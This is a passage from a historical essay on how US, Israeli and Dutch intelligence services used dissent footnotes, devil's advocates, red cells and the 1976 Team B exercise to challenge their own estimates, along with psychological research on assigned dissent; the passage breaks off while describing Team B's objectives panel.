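# Team B, red cells and competing hypotheses: how intelligence agencies have argued against their own estimates, and what that shows for disputes over AI forecasts

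## National Intelligence Estimates and the ways of challenging them

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgement of all US intelligence agencies on a question about a foreign country, such as how many missiles it will have in five years or whether its government is about to fall. The Director of Central Intelligence issued these papers from 1950 until the Director of National Intelligence took over in 2005. Presidents have used them to set defence budgets. Some have been badly wrong, so governments have tried several ways of improving estimates by appointing people to argue against them. In the best-known case, in 1976, panels of outsiders soon known as Team B wrote their own version of an estimate on Soviet strategic forces. Israel appointed official devil's advocates after the 1973 war, a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reworked an American estimate of missile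 threats in 1998, and the CIA set up a "red cell" to write contrary papers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have organised similar disputes since 2022. The recurring argument is over when an appointed opponent improves a judgement and when he distorts it.

### How the agencies write an estimate

Walter Bedell Smith, the general who took over the CIA in October 1950, gave the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) its lasting form. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, called it the most authoritative analysis the agencies produce, and the one for which they pool all their evidence. The procedure was slow and rather formal, to judge by the CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, an account from the early 1960s. A small CIA staff, the Office of National Estimates, drew up a list of questions called the "terms of reference". Representatives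 of the agencies then divided the work, with the State Department taking the political and economic questions and the armed services the military ones. The staff turned the answers into a draft, and a panel of senior advisers, the Board of National Estimates, decided which side the Director ought to take where the contributors disagreed.

Next, in a stage called "coordination", the agencies' representatives went through the text word by word with the Board, correcting facts and arguing over emphasis. This took an afternoon for a short paper and twenty or more day-long sessions for a hard one. Anyone who still disagreed could write a dissenting footnote, and the heads of the agencies made a last attempt to settle the matter at their weekly meeting. The finished paper was the Director's, and the other heads could argue with him or dissent but could not outvote him.

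The agencies wanted few footnotes. The CIA's writer pointed out that a badly split paper forces the policymaker to do the work of intelligence, for which he is far less well prepared. Describing his own institution's work, the writer also denied that coordination turned estimates into bland compromise. He said the agencies gave up small points but almost never the crucial ones. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher for half a century, remembered coordination differently in an essay reprinted in Bruce's *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016). Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, one analyst drafted a paper arguing that the old obstacles to German reunification were giving way. Each of his colleagues asked for a small change to avoid an overstatement or a misreading. A senior reviewer then removed what remained of the argument from the key judgements, so a reader would have had to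 search the paper to find it.

The bargaining over estimates of Soviet weapons was harder because money depended on the result. Price (1980), in *The DCI's Role in Producing Strategic Intelligence Estimates*, drew on more than fifty interviews with officials and others to trace how the CIA and the Pentagon fought over these estimates. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both worried that the armed services inflated Soviet forces to protect their own budgets. From the Nixon years, critics instead accused the CIA of a liberal bias that made it underrate Soviet aims. By 1957 the CIA was writing the main text and the services were dissenting in footnotes. The Board insisted that the CIA speak with one voice, so a minority inside the CIA could not add a footnote of its own.

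During the 1960s, dissents from the estimates grew into long notes and appendices, which the Nixon administration complained in 1969 were confusing. By the end of the 1970s, the drafters were setting out rival views in the main text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the law now requires an estimate to include alternate views whenever the National Intelligence Council, which runs the process, considers it appropriate.

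### Capabilities and intentions

The CIA's writer noticed that nobody used the footnotes to dissent over known facts, and people seldom dissented over facts that somebody could in principle find out. They dissented over the future, and he thought they did so for much the same reason that people enjoy horse racing.

That observation underlies a distinction that was central to most of the later disputes, between estimates of capabilities (what a country has or could build) and estimates of intentions (what its leaders mean to do). Photographs and intercepted signals are direct evidence of capabilities but provide little evidence of intentions. George Bush, who had run the CIA in 1976, remarked two years later that a camera can be used to count missiles but cannot record an argument behind the closed doors of the Politburo. An earlier director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that predicting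 an enemy's intentions would take a crystal ball.

A forecast of capabilities a few years out is partly a forecast of intentions, because the missiles of 1965 will exist only if somebody orders them. A March 1956 estimate in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* shows the difficulty. It described the bomber force the Soviet Union could acquire by 1959, said the Soviets would probably acquire it, and then warned that this could not be predicted with confidence. A "could" estimate states what a party is able to do, without the claim about probability that a likelihood estimate makes. An August 1958 estimate credited the Soviet Union with the technical and industrial capability to have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962, which is a "could" estimate but very easy to read as a prediction.

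Intentions are hard to estimate because they are secret, and because sometimes they have not been formed yet. In a 1961 estimate, the drafters wrote that there was a good chance the Soviet leaders had not themselves decided how many missiles they wanted. The Soviet decision would also depend on what the United States built, which American estimators deliberately left out. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), an NIE deals with foreign developments and is not a "net assessment" of two sides' forces. The restriction was meant to keep estimators away from American policy, but it also meant they had to guess at a foreign government's moves without discussing America's own.

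Analysts also mirror-image, assuming that another party thinks and chooses as they would. Davis did not attribute this to ignorance, since the analysts who judged in 1962 that Khrushchev would not station nuclear missiles in Cuba included people who had studied him for years. Where their knowledge ran out, they assumed he would do what seemed sensible to an American-trained rationalist. They learned afterwards that Khrushchev had feared losing power if he refused his generals some answer to American nuclear superiority, and that putting missiles in Cuba had seemed safer to him.

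### Too many missiles, then too few

In 1955 the Soviet air force probably flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past a reviewing stand repeatedly, in different formations. American observers thought they had seen at least twenty, and inferred a total of up to forty. The CIA and the Air Force then projected between 500 and 800 Bisons by mid-1960, over the objections of the Army and Navy, and Eisenhower raised production of the American B-52 in steps to 20 a month. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. The CIA lowered its figures after its U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields and factories in 1956.

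The "missile gap" repeated the same mistake with a newer weapon, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In late 1957, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs in 1960. The Soviet Union had put two into service by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and it never had more than the United States during the supposed gap.

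In the estimate of August 1960, printed as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the drafters admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs and could not positively identify any launching site except the test range. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production habits, and the number of missiles an attacker would need to cripple American bomber bases, but that number varied so much with the assumptions that they gave up relying on it. They ended with three illustrative programmes. The Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one, the Air Force the largest, and the Army and Navy the smallest, while the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Joint Staff, with a senior Defense Department official, expected something between the middle one and the largest. The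 table gives the choices as numbers of operational launchers, with the 1961 figures from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised forecast that followed later that year.

| Agency | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1963 | Revised forecast in 1961 for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | 250 |
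| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 75–125 |

The agencies had the same evidence but disagreed about Soviet aims and about how to treat the absence of evidence. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued in a footnote that Soviet rulers would not settle for deterrence and would seek the power to impose their will or to destroy the United States. His Army counterpart made a more modest and better point. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative, since analysts had looked for deployed missiles without finding any, and that dismissing this evidence as insufficient invited overestimation.

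He was right, and so, apparently, were a few members of the CIA's estimates staff. Price was told that they had expected only a handful of Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s. The CIA was the one agency whose minorities got no footnote, so the President could not have learned their view from the estimate.

Satellite photographs settled most of the dispute over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960, but Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that large parts of Siberia remained unphotographed until late 1961, and until then Air Force generals could argue the worst case. The revised estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50. Both sides accepted that the first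 Soviet ICBM had performed well in tests. The Air Force concluded that the Soviet Union must have deployed it in large numbers, while the others concluded that it was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Soviet leaders were waiting for a better one.

Having overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1950s, the estimators underestimated them in the 1960s. In March 1963, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, they wrote that their evidence did not indicate a Soviet attempt to outstrip or even match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. By October 1972 American intelligence was counting 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, against 1,054 American ones. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concluded that forecasts in the 1960s fell short by about as many launchers as those of the 1950s had overshot, though the later error was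 a much smaller share of a much larger force. It attributed the later error to a failure to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to catch up. Khrushchev had held total defence spending roughly steady by cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles, but the men who overthrew him in 1964 expanded both.

In 1961, while lowering their forecast, the estimators remarked that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Nine years at the higher rate comes to 1,350, which together with the hundred or so they already expected is close to the force of 1972. The match is partly luck, since the build-up did not run at an even pace. Still, one estimate of what the Soviet Union could build was far too high for 1960, and another was about right for 1972. Neither estimates of what it could build nor forecasts of what it would build were always the safer guide.

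The Air Force usually guessed high, but it also made this mistake. Price cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found that both civilian and military estimates of Soviet land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers were too low in the middle and late 1960s. By the mid-1970s, these underestimates were the error critics remembered. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director, charged in 1976 that the agency's analysts tended to make one type of error systematically, in line with the prevailing opinions of American intellectuals. Such criticism led to the demand for outside review that produced Team B.

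### Appointing an opponent

Unlike a footnote, which records a disagreement that two agencies already have, the methods below create disagreement on purpose. They are all forms of alternative analysis, which means any deliberate attempt to come up with explanations or outcomes other than the prevailing one.

| Method | Who argues | From what evidence | For how long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
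| Devil's advocacy | A person or small group with orders to oppose a judgement, whether or not they disagree with it | Usually the evidence behind the judgement | One paper or review | A case against the judgement, which its authors may accept or reject |
| Competitive analysis | Two or more separate teams | The same evidence for each team | One exercise with a deadline | Rival estimates to compare |
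| Red cell | A standing unit, sometimes writing from an adversary's point of view | Whatever the unit finds useful, with room for speculation | Indefinitely | A series of unconventional or opposing papers |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) | Nobody in particular; one analyst or a team follows a procedure | Each item of evidence, checked against every rival explanation | The length of one analysis | The explanation with the least evidence against it |

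Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) challenges an estimate through a set procedure, while the other three methods depend on a person whose job is to disagree. People expect two quite different things from such a person.

The hope is that an assigned opponent will expose weak assumptions. Experts work from a mental model of how a country usually behaves, and Davis thought they could hardly work without one. The model serves them well until something unprecedented happens, and then the people who know the most have the most to unlearn. He compared this kind of analysis to a nuclear power plant, which is excellent for production between meltdowns but needs redundant safeguards. He thought a challenge was worthwhile even if the analysts reviewed their reasoning and kept their original answer. Some experimental evidence supports bringing in disagreement. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in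 Intelligence Analysis*, reviewed research on teams and reported that most problem-solving groups do better when their members start with different opinions about the answer. However, those members actually held their opinions, and an assigned opponent may not believe the position they argue.

One suspicion about assigned opponents is that they reach the conclusions they were picked to reach. The Air Force was never formally a devil's advocate, but it was a standing opponent with a known leaning. It gave the highest estimate of launchers in 1960 and again in 1961, after the photographs had come in. Hastie reports a theoretical result by Randall Calvert that explains why such an opponent is of limited use. Under many conditions, a colleague biased towards your view is a better source of contrary information than one biased against it. You learn very little when a habitual critic objects, because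 he would probably have objected anyway, whereas an ally objects only when something has persuaded him to. If the Air Force had endorsed the Army's estimate of 200 launchers in 1960, Eisenhower would have learned a good deal from the endorsement alone. He could learn nothing from its own estimate of 700 until somebody had examined the reasons for it.

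## Devil's advocates after the 1973 war, and whether assigned dissent works

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. That day's Central Intelligence Bulletin, the CIA's digest for senior officials, said that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. It said an attack would make little sense for Egypt while President Sadat was changing the direction of his policies, and would be suicidal for the normally cautious Syrian president. On 4 October the agencies had jointly reported that major fighting was unlikely in the immediate future. They knew that Syria was massing troops near the Golan Heights, but on 3 October the CIA had circulated a Syrian officer's explanation that his army feared an Israeli attack.

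The errors continued after the war began. In a special estimate dated 6 October, the agencies thought it almost certain that heavy fighting would last no more than a week and expected the Israelis to push the Egyptians back across the Suez Canal within days. The war lasted nearly three weeks.

Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had much more evidence and made the same mistake. Its director, Eli Zeira, and his senior analysts relied on what Israelis later called "the Concept": Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Both assumptions were reasonable, given what the two countries could hope to win. But Sadat wanted only to get an army across the canal and force a negotiation, which did not require defeating Israel. The analysts had not allowed for a war with so limited an aim. As long as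 they believed the Concept, they could keep explaining Egyptian troop movements as exercises.

Israeli and American officials concluded that the analysts had enough facts but had reasoned badly from them. Both countries then considered appointing an official whose job was to disagree. Israel created the post and has kept it for half a century, while the American agencies discussed the idea for sixteen months and dropped it.

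### The American challenge mechanism, 1973 to 1975

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for a month when the 1973 war began. In June, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had asked him to make analysts present alternative interpretations and avoid consensus language. On 27 October, three weeks after the war began, Colby wrote to Kissinger that the agencies must somehow build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their work. His staff proposed a challenger from outside the agencies. They thought that analysts had stopped reacting to alarms after many false ones, and that colleagues who agreed with one another had grown too sure. A note with the recommendations predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but disagree about the details.

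In January 1974 Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the government. He then asked Colby how to make the role permanent. The Office of National Estimates had closed by then, and senior specialists called National Intelligence Officers ran the estimates. Graham suggested that the officer in charge of an estimate could appoint someone to search earlier papers for weak points. For estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, he proposed that the advocate write an "artificial" dissent, to be printed in an annex and clearly labelled as artificial. By November his staff had tried an advocate three times, including once on a paper about Soviet détente policy.

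The Product Review Division, a small office that checked the quality of the agencies' papers, spent most of 1974 studying the question. Its staff mainly interviewed present and former managers and the National Intelligence Officers, whose papers a devil's advocate would attack. Most opposed making the role permanent. They preferred that working analysts argue things out early, and they pointed out that papers for the White House were often due too soon for a formal challenge. Some expected the advocate to drift towards extreme positions, partly because he and everyone else would know he was playing a part. One officer asked what he was supposed to do with the advocate's paper, since passing it on would mean asking policymakers to worry about a view that his own analysts saw no reason to accept.

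Some of the people interviewed had a partial answer to that question. A former head of CIA analysis thought a challenge might be worth making when an outcome judged unlikely would have very serious consequences for the United States. A former official of the Office of National Estimates wanted the main judgement to stay as definite as the evidence allowed, with a separate worst-case analysis for such questions. Policymakers would then have known which paper was the forecast. The staff also listed ways of making the role permanent, from a temporary challenger to an office as large as the National Intelligence Officers' organisation. They remarked that the options managers found most acceptable were those least likely to have any real effect.

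Richard Shryock, the division's chief, had led the inquiry into the October failure and thought his colleagues had misunderstood the advocate's purpose. He wanted the advocate to remind analysts of things they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed, not to write dissents for the President. He thought the advocate could do this best if he did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current reporting. George Carver, who headed the National Intelligence Officers, objected in a memorandum he titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. Carver was answering a stronger claim than Shryock had made, since a person can check a majority's reasoning without presuming that it is wrong.

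In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. The officer in charge of each estimate would report the main disputes and the contrary opinions he had considered. An advocate would be appointed only when a paper was unusually important, contained clearly controversial judgements, or could do serious harm if it was wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who would follow the paper from beginning to end, collect other people's dissents along with his own, and report in writing to the Director when a mistake could be very damaging. Carver, one of the idea's leading sceptics, would have decided when to appoint an advocate.

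No record of a decision by Colby has come to light. The managers who would have run the system saw little need for it, and by then the war was sixteen months in the past. The system might not have caught the October error anyway, because analysts made that error in a daily bulletin and a watch report, and the managers thought devil's advocates were least suited to such hurried work. The better-known Team B exercise of 1976 had separate origins, although Graham took part in it. In 1977 the CIA created a Senior Review Panel of three experts, whose duties included acting as devil's advocates. When the panel reviewed the technique in 1982, its members found a mixed record and some real benefits, and they recommended trying it experimentally on one or two subjects, which was about the stage Graham had reached in January 1974.

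### The Israeli office and October 2023

Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, Israel's chief justice. One of its proposals, an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, never took hold because the agencies and successive prime ministers opposed it. Other changes lasted longer. The army's regional commands, the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet security service were given their own analysts to compete with Aman. The army also created a department inside Aman to criticise Aman's assessments. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

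*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) gives the fullest description of the devil's advocate office's work. Kuperwasser drew on his five years, ending in 2006, as head of Aman's research division, which the office criticised. Experienced officers with a reputation for unusual thinking staffed the office and wrote papers challenging the division's assessments. The papers went straight to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision makers, so the analysts under criticism could not block them. The office also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any other analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with his own department, and senior officers were not supposed to hold it against him.

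Analysts seldom wrote those memos. Kuperwasser suggested this might be because the official assessment already contained their opinions. But a junior analyst who feared for his career would also have kept quiet, so we can't tell from the number of memos which explanation is right.

Israel's devil's advocate office has never had the power to make anybody act on its reports. In a popular version of the story, Israel has a "tenth man" rule, under which the tenth person in a room must disagree if the other nine agree. William Kaplan's Toronto Star article, as summarised by Daily Alert, adds that nobody may ignore the tenth man's reports. In the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The vessel's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such missiles. The devil's advocate had argued from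 existing reports that it did. *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, counts this among the cases in which the office had an impact. It is better evidence that the office could read reports well, because the warning did not protect the ship.

The office's influence varied with the people in charge. It was effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief, according to a Hebrew history by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, which Kobi Michael described in *Intelligence Supervision*, a January 2024 review for the Israeli research institute INSS. The history also found that people whose job is to shock and upset their colleagues strain relations with them, and may lose touch with the discussions they are meant to influence. A more basic problem was that analysts often wrote their arguments too vaguely, or mixed several together, for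 the critics to challenge them properly. Attempts to set up similar bodies in the Mossad and the Shin Bet failed.

By 2023 the office was weak. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, wrote that the army had cut its staff and lowered its commander's rank until it lost its relevance, and that competition among agencies had given way to consensus again. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the head of the office still challenged the prevailing assessment, that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet, four times in the weeks before its attack. He sent out papers on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at an annual assessment session on the 26th and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel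 and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. Hamas attacked on 7 October, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

The account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack. As he described it, he had correctly argued that Hamas would want a confrontation soon, but he had not identified a date or a mass raid across the border, so his warning would have been hard to turn into orders for the troops on the fence. He also had the problem that Calvert identified with habitual critics, because everyone who received his papers knew that his job was to oppose the prevailing assessment. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, concluded from the case that agencies should train all their analysts to question assumptions instead of depending on one designated contrarian.

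Sincere dissenters fared no better. Researchers at IDA, an American defence research institute, concluded that numerous junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm. According to Lawfare, a young non-commissioned officer warned her commanders in July 2023 that Hamas intended to carry out a massacre in the communities along the border. Over six months she wrote three warnings about exercises in which Hamas rehearsed such raids. Nobody had assigned her to disagree, and her evidence was more specific than the devil's advocate's, but her superiors did not act on it either. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza judge a critic more by whether he stirs up competition between interpretations than by whether events prove him right. By that standard the devil's advocate did much of his job in September 2023, which suggests it is too easy to meet.

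### The Dutch reviewer

The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Alexander Claver, who holds the post, described it in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He and a small team have full access to information and report directly to the service's director. In the early years the team reviewed dozens of finished papers annually, sometimes adding contrary analyses, scenario exercises or rival hypotheses. The team discusses each of its reports with the analysts who wrote the original paper, and Claver regards these conversations as essential to getting anyone to use the findings.

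He aims to test whether an assessment is logical and consistent, not to prove it wrong, which makes him more like a peer reviewer than the opponent that the Israeli office's nickname suggests. Claver says research shows that genuine criticism based on investigation works better than a staged performance, and he warns that too much opposition produces "contrarian fatigue".

The Dutch team's work expanded over time. It examined how far the service depended on information from foreign allies, and when money became tight from 2012 it designed a system for matching budgets to intelligence needs. Some departments began to see the team as an arm of management. More recently it has also started to check input data, models and algorithms, because a review of written assessments cannot catch a bias in the software that sorted the evidence. Claver is describing his own office, and he reports what it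 did but does not measure whether the service's judgements became more accurate.

He does say that a devil's advocate helps to balance false alarms against missed signals. A post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog makes a stronger claim, that devil's advocacy seems to reduce false alarms while finding more of the real connections. A reviewer could do both by reading the evidence better than the analysts had, but not by merely opposing the prevailing view. If the prevailing view is that nothing will happen, an advocate who merely opposes it will predict more of the real attacks but also raise more false alarms. A fair test of the Israeli office would therefore count its false warnings as well as its famous correct ones.

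### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

In 1974 some American managers doubted that a dissenter known to be acting a part would have the same effect as a real one, and psychologists have since tested this. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed up an earlier study in which a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of further support for what they already believed. The earlier study had not specified what the advocate privately thought. The new experiment compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose known opinion matched his assigned position, one whose known opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion the others did not know. It measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced.

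The sincere minority did better than all three. Even the advocate who was known to believe his assigned position did not have the same effect as a sincere dissenter, so the role itself seems to have weakened him. A likely reason is that a sincere dissenter risks annoying everyone by speaking up, which tells the others that he means it, and they can't learn this from someone who has been told to object.

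The earlier study suggests that an assigned advocate could do some harm, so Davis may have been too hopeful about challenges that leave the answer unchanged. If analysts spend the review thinking up new reasons for that answer, they will come out more confident in it without having examined it.

Other experiments concern evidence scattered among the members of a group. Suppose four people must choose between explanations A and B. All four know the same two facts in favour of B, and each also knows one fact in favour of A that the others lack. Each member therefore has more evidence for B and prefers it, although together they hold four facts for A and only two for B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and groups handle it badly, especially under time pressure. Hastie reports that group members tend to confirm and discuss a fact that everyone has, but tend to move on when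 somebody mentions a fact that only he has.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on groups in which each member held a critical clue. The groups that used it made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. Based on similar experiments, the researchers cautioned that the benefit might shrink when the evidence scattered among members was more misleading.

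These results can both be true, because the studies compared the assigned advocate with different alternatives. Waddell and colleagues found that he helped groups more than free discussion did, and Nemeth and colleagues found that he was less effective than a sincere dissenter. The outcomes also differed, since Waddell's team measured whether groups chose the right answer and Nemeth's measured the solutions that people came up with. An advocate might get a group to share all its facts without making anyone more inventive.

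The wider literature is less encouraging. Hastie concluded that assigned dissent had not consistently improved group judgement, citing the 2001 experiment, a 1986 study by David Schweiger and colleagues, and a 1990 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) by Charles Schwenk. It may still help in some conditions. Hastie notes that assigning members to argue for particular solutions worked best when groups had practised the method and swapped roles several times. Groups in which at least two people sincerely shared a minority opinion also seemed less likely to settle on an answer too early. A manager who accepted these findings would spend less time appointing an advocate and more time finding analysts who already disagree, and would avoid leaving any of them to argue alone.

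It is less clear how much of this applies to intelligence analysts. Researchers usually run such experiments on students, who meet briefly, receive all the evidence at the start, and have no reputation at stake. The experiments do scatter evidence among group members, which Hastie notes is normal in intelligence work, where a regional expert, a satellite-image specialist and a nuclear scientist may each hold a different part of the answer. But a hidden-profile experiment has a right answer that the group can reach by pooling what it knows. Analysts in September 1973 could have pooled every report they had and still disagreed about whether Sadat would fight a war he could not win. They also faced an enemy who was trying to deceive them.

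The differences could bias the results either way. Students can easily give up an opinion they formed half an hour ago, while an analyst may have defended his for ten years, so the experiments may overstate how far any dissenter can move people. They may also understate what a good devil's advocate can achieve, because a student advocate usually has no standing with the group, whereas the Israeli officers Kuperwasser described had earned the analysts' respect before they took the job. Laboratory groups also make the decision themselves, with the dissenter in the room, while the Israeli devil's advocate wrote to senior officers and politicians who could ignore his paper. Hastie could find no scientific evaluation of the more ambitious exercises, in which whole teams develop rival views, although he noted considerable informal enthusiasm for them.

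## How the Team A/Team B exercise of 1976 was set up and run

In 1976 the CIA had three outside panels study the secret evidence behind the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8, and write their own papers on parts of it. Officials called the agencies' estimators the A Team and the panels the B Teams, though "Team B" soon came to mean only the panel on Soviet objectives.

### The Board's complaint

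Albert Wohlstetter made the opening argument in 1974, when he published his finding about the low estimates of the 1960s. At the time, the public still associated the agencies with the missile gap. Richard Pipes led the objectives panel, and his partisan account of it, *Team B* (1986), puts Wohlstetter first among the influences on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). Executives, scientists, retired officers and public figures sat on the board and reviewed the agencies' work for the President.

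Pipes also mentioned a grim study of Soviet forces by John Collins of the Congressional Research Service, and the CIA's upward revision of its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent. But both appeared months after the Board had first complained, Collins's study in January 1976 and the CIA's revision in May. The new spending figures were also weaker evidence of Soviet strength than they looked. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, an annotated list of documents, Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told President Ford that the CIA had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, which made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces.

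Admiral George Anderson, the Board's chairman, handed its complaint to Ford on 8 August 1975. *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr* (1975) called the 1974 estimate "seriously misleading". The estimate's drafters had thought it extremely unlikely that Soviet leaders would conclude, within ten years, that they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. That judgement depended on American missiles surviving in their silos, submarines surviving at sea, and low-flying bombers getting past Soviet defences. Anderson thought the drafters had been too confident about all three.

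The threat to the silos depended on how accurately Soviet missiles could hit them. Anderson wrote that the data could support either the best case or the worst, and that the drafters had simply averaged the two. The two cases implied very different threats because accuracy matters much more than explosive power against a buried target. Near an explosion, blast pressure falls off roughly with the cube of the distance, so halving a warhead's miss distance has about the same effect on a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Anderson said that the accuracy he thought possible would mean an almost tenfold increase in explosive effect over the official estimate. By the cube rule, that corresponds to a miss distance a little less than half the official figure.

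Wohlstetter's evidence did not bear directly on any of this, because he had compared forecasts of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. Estimators who guessed that number too low had not necessarily underestimated the missiles' accuracy.

Anderson asked for "separate and competitive analyses" of the most important subjects. He also suggested that the agencies make the best case both for and against the view that the United States faced a serious problem. The CIA's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* describes a draft directive that would have let a group of officials and outsiders write its own estimate in two areas. A comparison of Soviet and American forces would have followed.

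William Colby, still the Director of Central Intelligence, strongly objected to outsiders second-guessing his staff, according to Pipes. With the unanimous support of the agencies' heads, he proposed that the Board first read the estimate being prepared. He sent it to Ford in November, saying it was more explicit about its uncertainties than earlier ones. His analysts seem to have taken the Soviet threat seriously. In the CIA's *Briefing Notes, Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* (1975), prepared for the Board, they described Soviet strategic programmes as "real and more proximate dangers" to the United States.

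Colby also offered an internal review of the CIA's past estimates of Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Lionel Olmer, the Board's executive secretary, later said the resulting study was so damning that Colby's successor had to accept the Board's plan. Olmer may have been partial, since he worked for the Board, but the CIA's own staff wrote the study.

George Bush replaced Colby in January 1976. In April three members of the Board reported weaknesses in the new estimate and asked again for a competitive analysis. They were Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola, the physicist Edward Teller, and John Foster of the engineering company TRW. Bush agreed. Ford faced a strong challenge that year from the right wing of his own party (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The internal review, the change of director and the election could each have contributed to Bush's decision.

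### The ground rules

George Carver, who had written "Devilish Advocacy", met Galvin in Chicago and then drafted the rules for this larger challenge, which he called "the PFIAB Treaty". When he asked Bush for permission to send the draft to Galvin on 26 May, Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on the note.

Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson, set out the twelve rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. Bush would choose three issues, and for each one he and the Board's committee would pick experts who were not working on the estimate. These panels would see all the government's information on their subject and finish their drafts at the same time as the agencies. The two sides would then exchange drafts and meet to discuss them. Cherne insisted that nobody use the meetings to seek compromise or consensus. Each side had to defend its use of evidence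 before people who knew the technical details equally well.

Both sides could then revise their drafts, and each would comment on the other's. After the agency heads discussed the whole package, Bush would issue the estimate as usual. Selected readers would also receive a separate volume with the panels' papers, the agencies' analyses of the same subjects and both sets of comments. Finally, a group of senior officials who used such estimates would review the experiment.

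In 1974, one officer had asked what he was supposed to do with a devil's advocate's paper. The separate volume dealt with that objection by giving the reader the challenge and the reply together. But the plan no longer included Anderson's idea of making the best case on each side. The rules required the panels' members to be experts, but not to hold a range of opinions.

The three issues were the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. Anderson had raised the first two, both questions about capabilities, in his letter. The third, a question about intentions, replaced his worry about submarines, although the objectives panel still wrote about anti-submarine warfare.

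The A Team was only loosely a team. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the agencies had scheduled the estimate and started work on it before the panels existed. The estimate covered far more than the three issues, and its civilian and military contributors disagreed among themselves on many points. Senator Gary Hart added that the Defense Department had more people working on it than either the CIA or the State Department.

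### The objectives panel

The CIA filled the technical panels easily but had trouble finding a leader for the third. Pipes, who eventually took the job, learned later that Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, had refused to release the CIA's first choice and that the second had declined for personal reasons. Pipes was a historian of Russia at Harvard with little government experience, but he was a known critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. Before accepting, he asked whether the panel was supposed to judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. Officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could.

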